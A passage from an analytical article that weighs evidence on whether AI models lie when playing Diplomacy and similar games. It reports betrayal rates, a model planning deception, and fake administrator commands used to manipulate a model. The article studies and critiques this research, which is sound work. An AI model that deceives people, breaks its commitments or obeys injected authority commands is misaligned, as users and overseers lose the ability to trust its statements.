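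Duffy may be right about the viewers, but he cited no survey of them. People who choose to watch chatbots play Diplomacy are probably not the most frightened to begin with. The effect would also depend on viewers seeing the mistakes, and the articles and videos about the project left out nearly all of them.

By the time of the interview Duffy had a business to promote, Good Start Labs, which he runs and co-founded with Marques. According to Shipper's article for Every, *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), the money came from General Catalyst, Inovia, Every itself and individual investors. The company uses games to evaluate models and to generate training data for AI developers, and Duffy said it had already done evaluations with OpenAI and Cohere. Its next game was to be Bad Cards, in which players compete to give the funniest answer, because he thought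 models weren't very funny.

Data on deception is part of what the company sells. In the announcement, Every says that lying, cheating and betrayal make AI Diplomacy "an ideal source of training data on model alignment and deception". It also promises public leaderboards for betrayal, for winning and for how much a prompt changes a model's behaviour. Duffy therefore had a commercial reason to stress both that models differ in character and that training can change them. His remark about the draws supports neither point. Saying that Claude misunderstood the rules is also worse advertising than saying it would rather lose than lie, which makes his explanation a little more believable.

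Shipper also discussed the new company the same day on TBPN, a technology talk show. TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper spins out Good Start Labs from Every* (2025) gives "that Claude refuses to lie" as the project's most notable finding. The digest doesn't mention draws, and it is machine-made, so the wording may not be Shipper's.

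## What measurements say about which models lie

The research paper that grew out of AI Diplomacy doesn't test the popular claim that Claude lies less than o3. Duffy and colleagues released it in August 2025, and it appeared the following March in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in a special track on AI alignment. They developed a way to count broken promises but applied it to only four models, none of which was o3 or a Claude model. The paper's evidence on the claim is indirect, and some of it goes against the claim.

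### How well the models played

In the 15 launch runs, a model's result depended partly on its country and its neighbours. For the paper, the team held both constant. The model under test always played France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, played the other powers. Each model played 20 games, with three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games stopped at the end of the game year 1925.

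A model's score is the number of years it survived plus the supply centres it held at the end. A winner also gets a point for every year left before 1925. If years count from 1900, as the published scores imply, a France that reaches 1925 with 12 centres scores 37. A France that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10, or 53.

o3 came top with 41.2 ± 3.1, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, followed with 40.6 ± 3.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had put one of o3's betrayals down to a typo, scored 39.5. Even Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, scored 38.1. The margins of error overlap so much that the order of these models could easily change with another 20 games. The test does separate them from the weakest model, Google's small Gemma 3 12B, which scored 29.4.

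The table of scores includes no Claude models, although Duffy and colleagues list Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and 3.7 Sonnet among the models they used. So the paper can't show whether Claude failed to win in June because of bad luck, weak play or scruples.

The team noticed that other players stayed on good terms with o3 even as its armies grew, which was less true of Kimi-K2. They wondered whether these good relations were holding o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from friends. So they reran the test for both models in no-press mode, where players can't send messages and so can't make promises or lie about their plans.

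With messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.79). Without messages, it won by 3.1 points (p = 0.021). Its lead in the games without messages may have come from better planning or better orders. The paper reports that o3's error rate hardly rose as it gained units, while most models made more mistakes.

The comparison covers only two models, and the paper doesn't report a test of whether the change from 0.65 to 3.1 could be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show that deceit was useless to o3 in the launch games, where its opponents were stronger. But if o3 had depended on deceit, its lead should have shrunk when nobody could talk.

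### Counting broken promises

To measure reliability, the team used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges. One picked out the promises in France's messages, keeping only the clearest if there were several. The other compared each promise with France's next orders to decide whether France had kept it. The betrayal rate is the share of promises France broke over eight games per model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average rate, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 the highest, 51.2%. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral-Small fell in between. The rates differ greatly with the kind of promise:

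| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or lend support. They differed much more in how often they broke promises to stay neutral. A model can break a promise of support by forgetting it, but to break a promise of neutrality it normally has to order a move against the other player or help someone else's attack. The neutrality column is therefore probably the best guide to treachery. Kimi-K2 broke these promises almost three times as often as Gemini.

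A model's overall rate also depends on which kinds of promises it makes. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were for joint attacks, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi-K2 and kept each kind as often as it actually did, its overall rate would have been about 40%. So the mix of promises accounts for roughly a third of the gap between the two models.

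The judges were only moderately reliable. Duffy and colleagues compared three judges on 50 messages and found that the judges agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and by these figures chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. All three judges were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they could make the same mistakes.

### When a broken promise is a lie

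A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false when making it. The tracker compares messages with orders, so it can't tell a lie from several other things that happen often in these games.

The model may have broken its promise because it got the order wrong. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the orders in the benchmark. When a model keeps getting an order wrong, the harness makes the unit hold, so it can't give the support the model promised. The model may also have forgotten the promise. According to the prompts, a player doesn't see the full negotiations when it writes its orders and must pass on anything important in a summary.

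Some statements counted as promises may not have been promises. The first judge's instructions were to count phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. It was also told to count conditional offers, but a player that withholds its side of a bargain because the other player didn't deliver hasn't necessarily betrayed anyone. A model can also break a promise because its plan changed after it made the promise.

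The statements of intent that the harness collects every turn could settle many of these cases, but the two judges' prompts don't include them. If a third judge read these statements, the team could estimate how many broken promises were planned.

One of the paper's examples shows what the tracker misses. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, sent an ultimatum to Italy, played by Devstral-Small, demanding that it withdraw its armies from Tyrolia and Venice. In return, France would move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany, after which the two could "discuss a DMZ [demilitarised zone] in the Alps". This was a strange concession, because Tuscany borders Rome.

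Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded it in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and that moving it to Rome would prepare for further expansion.

Duffy and colleagues call this a betrayal, which seems right, but their tracker might well have recorded a kept promise. The tracker checks only the next set of orders. France had offered to move an army to Tuscany, and an army got there. The attack came three turns after the ultimatum, so the tracker would have detected it only if France had made a new promise that spring.

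The diary entry doesn't prove that the original offer was a lie either. Kimi-K2 wrote it after the army was in Tuscany. It may have planned the invasion from the start or noticed in 1908 that Rome was within reach. An entry from autumn 1906 could show which, but the paper doesn't quote one.

The same paper has one anecdote that fits o3's reputation. In another game, o3 played Russia and offered Kimi-K2's Turkey a ceasefire in exchange for Constantinople. Kimi-K2 accepted, although it could have defended itself. On the next turn, o3 took Constantinople and broke the ceasefire by also moving against Ankara. Kimi-K2 still gave o3 intelligence about Italy while losing, and Turkey had been eliminated by autumn 1905. This comes from a single game, however, and the account includes no diary entry in which o3 planned to break the ceasefire.

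### What the paper adds about Claude

The paper's only distinctive finding about a Claude model is that Opus 4, unlike the others, didn't rate more players as enemies as it gained supply centres.

This suggests Opus was friendly, but it is weaker evidence that Opus was honest. The ratings are self-reported and don't reliably correlate with keeping promises. Kimi-K2 and the other players gave each other matching ratings 60–70% of the time, so it had a fairly accurate idea of where it stood with them, yet it had the highest betrayal rate of the four. A model could also rate everyone as a friend and then attack them by mistake or on impulse.

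Every's launch claim that Opus "refused to betray anyone" remains untested. Testing it would be fairly cheap by the standards of AI research, since running the 20-game benchmark cost $250 for o3, the most expensive model, and the promise tracker needs only eight games.

### How much depends on the prompt and the opponents

Another experiment in the paper suggests that a model's style may reflect its prompt as well as its character. Models often ordered their units to hold, which wastes turns, so the team rewrote the instructions three times, making them more aggressive each time. Mistral-Small gave hold orders 58.9% of the time with the original prompt, and 45.8%, 40.8% and 24.1% with the successive rewrites. The last version included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and described the model's units as "conquistadors, not castle guards".

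Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the original prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one, without being retrained. An observer might have called it timid or warlike, depending on whether they saw the early or the later games.

The paper doesn't report how these prompts affected betrayal rates, which would have been more useful for the argument about Claude. A model ordered to capture something every turn would probably break more promises of neutrality, but this is a guess.

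A model's behavior also depends on its opponents. Kimi-K2 bullied Devstral-Small but gave in to o3. A betrayal rate from games against six small models may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model treats its equals. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, along with the use of a single country, the 1925 cut-off and the three rounds of negotiation.

The researchers also tested whether lying works. They gave Turkey, which every other power hated, one round of messages to win over at least one of them, and chose the method it would use. Three models took turns as Turkey, and Mistral-Small played all the other powers. Lies succeeded 11% of the time. Lies and sincere apologies both did markedly better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Fake administrator commands ordering the recipient to obey succeeded 31% of the time.

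Turkey lied on instruction, so those numbers measure Mistral-Small's gullibility more than any player's dishonesty. The 2025 version of the paper drew a general conclusion about how vulnerable "models" are to manipulation. The conference version narrows this to Mistral-Small "and possibly other models", which is all the experiment supports.

### Later results for Claude

In September 2026, a chart posted on X reportedly showed the reverse of the earlier story, with Claude models lying and betraying most at Diplomacy and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra winning without needing to. No author, method or data for the chart has been found. It is weak evidence without the number of games, the prompts, the opponents and the definition of a lie. Under the 2025 tracker, even the most reliable of the four models broke a third of its promises, so counting every broken promise as a lie could make almost any model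 look treacherous. Even a sound chart about newer Claude models wouldn't show that Every was wrong about Opus 4.

There is slightly better evidence that Claude no longer loses. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a table of scores for 15 models, has Gemini 3 Pro first at 60%, with o3 at 58%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%. But the page has no explanation of what the percentages measure or who ran the games, and it comes from a company that sells AI evaluations. If the scores are reliable, a newer Claude plays about as well as o3, but they don't show whether Claude had to lie to reach that level.

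A test in another game leaves little doubt that recent Claude models can deceive. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to survive among good players who vote on whom to execute. Copies of one model played the good team and copies of another the evil team. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, GPT-6 Astra finished about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which means it should win about 92% of games between them.

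In one game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil side against Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, the evil leader. One of his helpers, who had a secret power to replace him if he died, worked out privately that the town would have "no way to know" and publicly demanded his execution. She also persuaded the town that if the game continued afterwards, it should next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player really was the Saint, and evil wins if the Saint is executed.

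A Claude model planned this deception, as its private reasoning shows. But the game assigns some players to the evil team, and they can hardly play without lying. Patel measured how well models deceive when their role calls for it, not how readily they choose to deceive.

### Letting the models choose

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that choice in *LieCraft*. They object to testing deception with familiar games, and cite the AI Diplomacy paper as an example. Strategy guides for Diplomacy are common online, so a model may have learned from them how a devious player is supposed to behave. They also borrow from game studies the idea of a "magic circle", a space in which players suspend the normal rules of social life. A model that recognises it is playing a game may lie there and nowhere else.

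Matthew Olson, the first-listed author, is also the last-listed author on the Diplomacy paper, which recommends the game partly because it resists memorisation. The two positions are partly compatible. A model can't memorise the right moves, but it can learn from text about Diplomacy that players betray each other, and o3 may have been playing that role.

In LieCraft, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate on a mission or sabotage it. The rules stay the same across ten scenarios, including hospital triage, insurance claims and parenting. All 12 models tested were willing to act unethically, hide their intentions and lie. One was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had betrayed Austria in the May 2025 Diplomacy game. The researchers left out o3 and Claude 4 Opus because of the cost, so this study also lacks measurements of the two models at the centre of the popular story.

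LieCraft is still partly open to its own objection, because it is also a game with points. It sets the rewards so that a saboteur can expect to score more than a cooperator, to make up for the risk of getting caught. A model that chooses sabotage may therefore just be trying to win. But because the game uses hospital and insurance stories, the lying can't be excused as an accepted part of Diplomacy.

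### Does a model have a fixed level of honesty?

*When Agents Lie*, by Shi, Zhang and colleagues, found that a model's honesty depends on the game it is playing, contrary to the popular story that honesty is a fixed trait of the model. The paper, which won a best-paper award at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested three models in six simple games, each repeated for ten rounds. In every round a model wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then acted. The same model ranged from perfect honesty in some games to almost never doing what it had announced in others.

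The private plans also helped to separate lies from changes of mind. In the games with the most deception, models had already planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. For GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, the figure was above 96% in two games. In one, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. In the other, people want to visit a bar only if most of the others stay at home.

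A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems to suggest the opposite. It tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, in single rounds of similar games. On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of cases. GPT-5.1 then read their reasoning and rated how aware they seemed of breaking a promise. Most of the models usually showed no such awareness.

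The difference may come from the set-up. In the companion study, the researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they hadn't chosen to make. The models also didn't write a plan before the announcement. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* counts any mismatch between announcement and action as a lie, but a model that never mentions the announcement in its reasoning seems more to have ignored it than lied. AI Diplomacy is more like *When Agents Lie*, because in both the models make their own promises and record their intentions.

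*When Agents Lie* also offers a possible explanation for Claude's most famous defeat. When Shi and colleagues put different models in the same group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. This mismatch produced payoff gaps of up to five points, which appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Speaking last didn't help the model that differed from the others. Opus's trust in o3's offer of a four-way draw looks like the same kind of mismatch, which can make a player lose whether or not it would lie itself.
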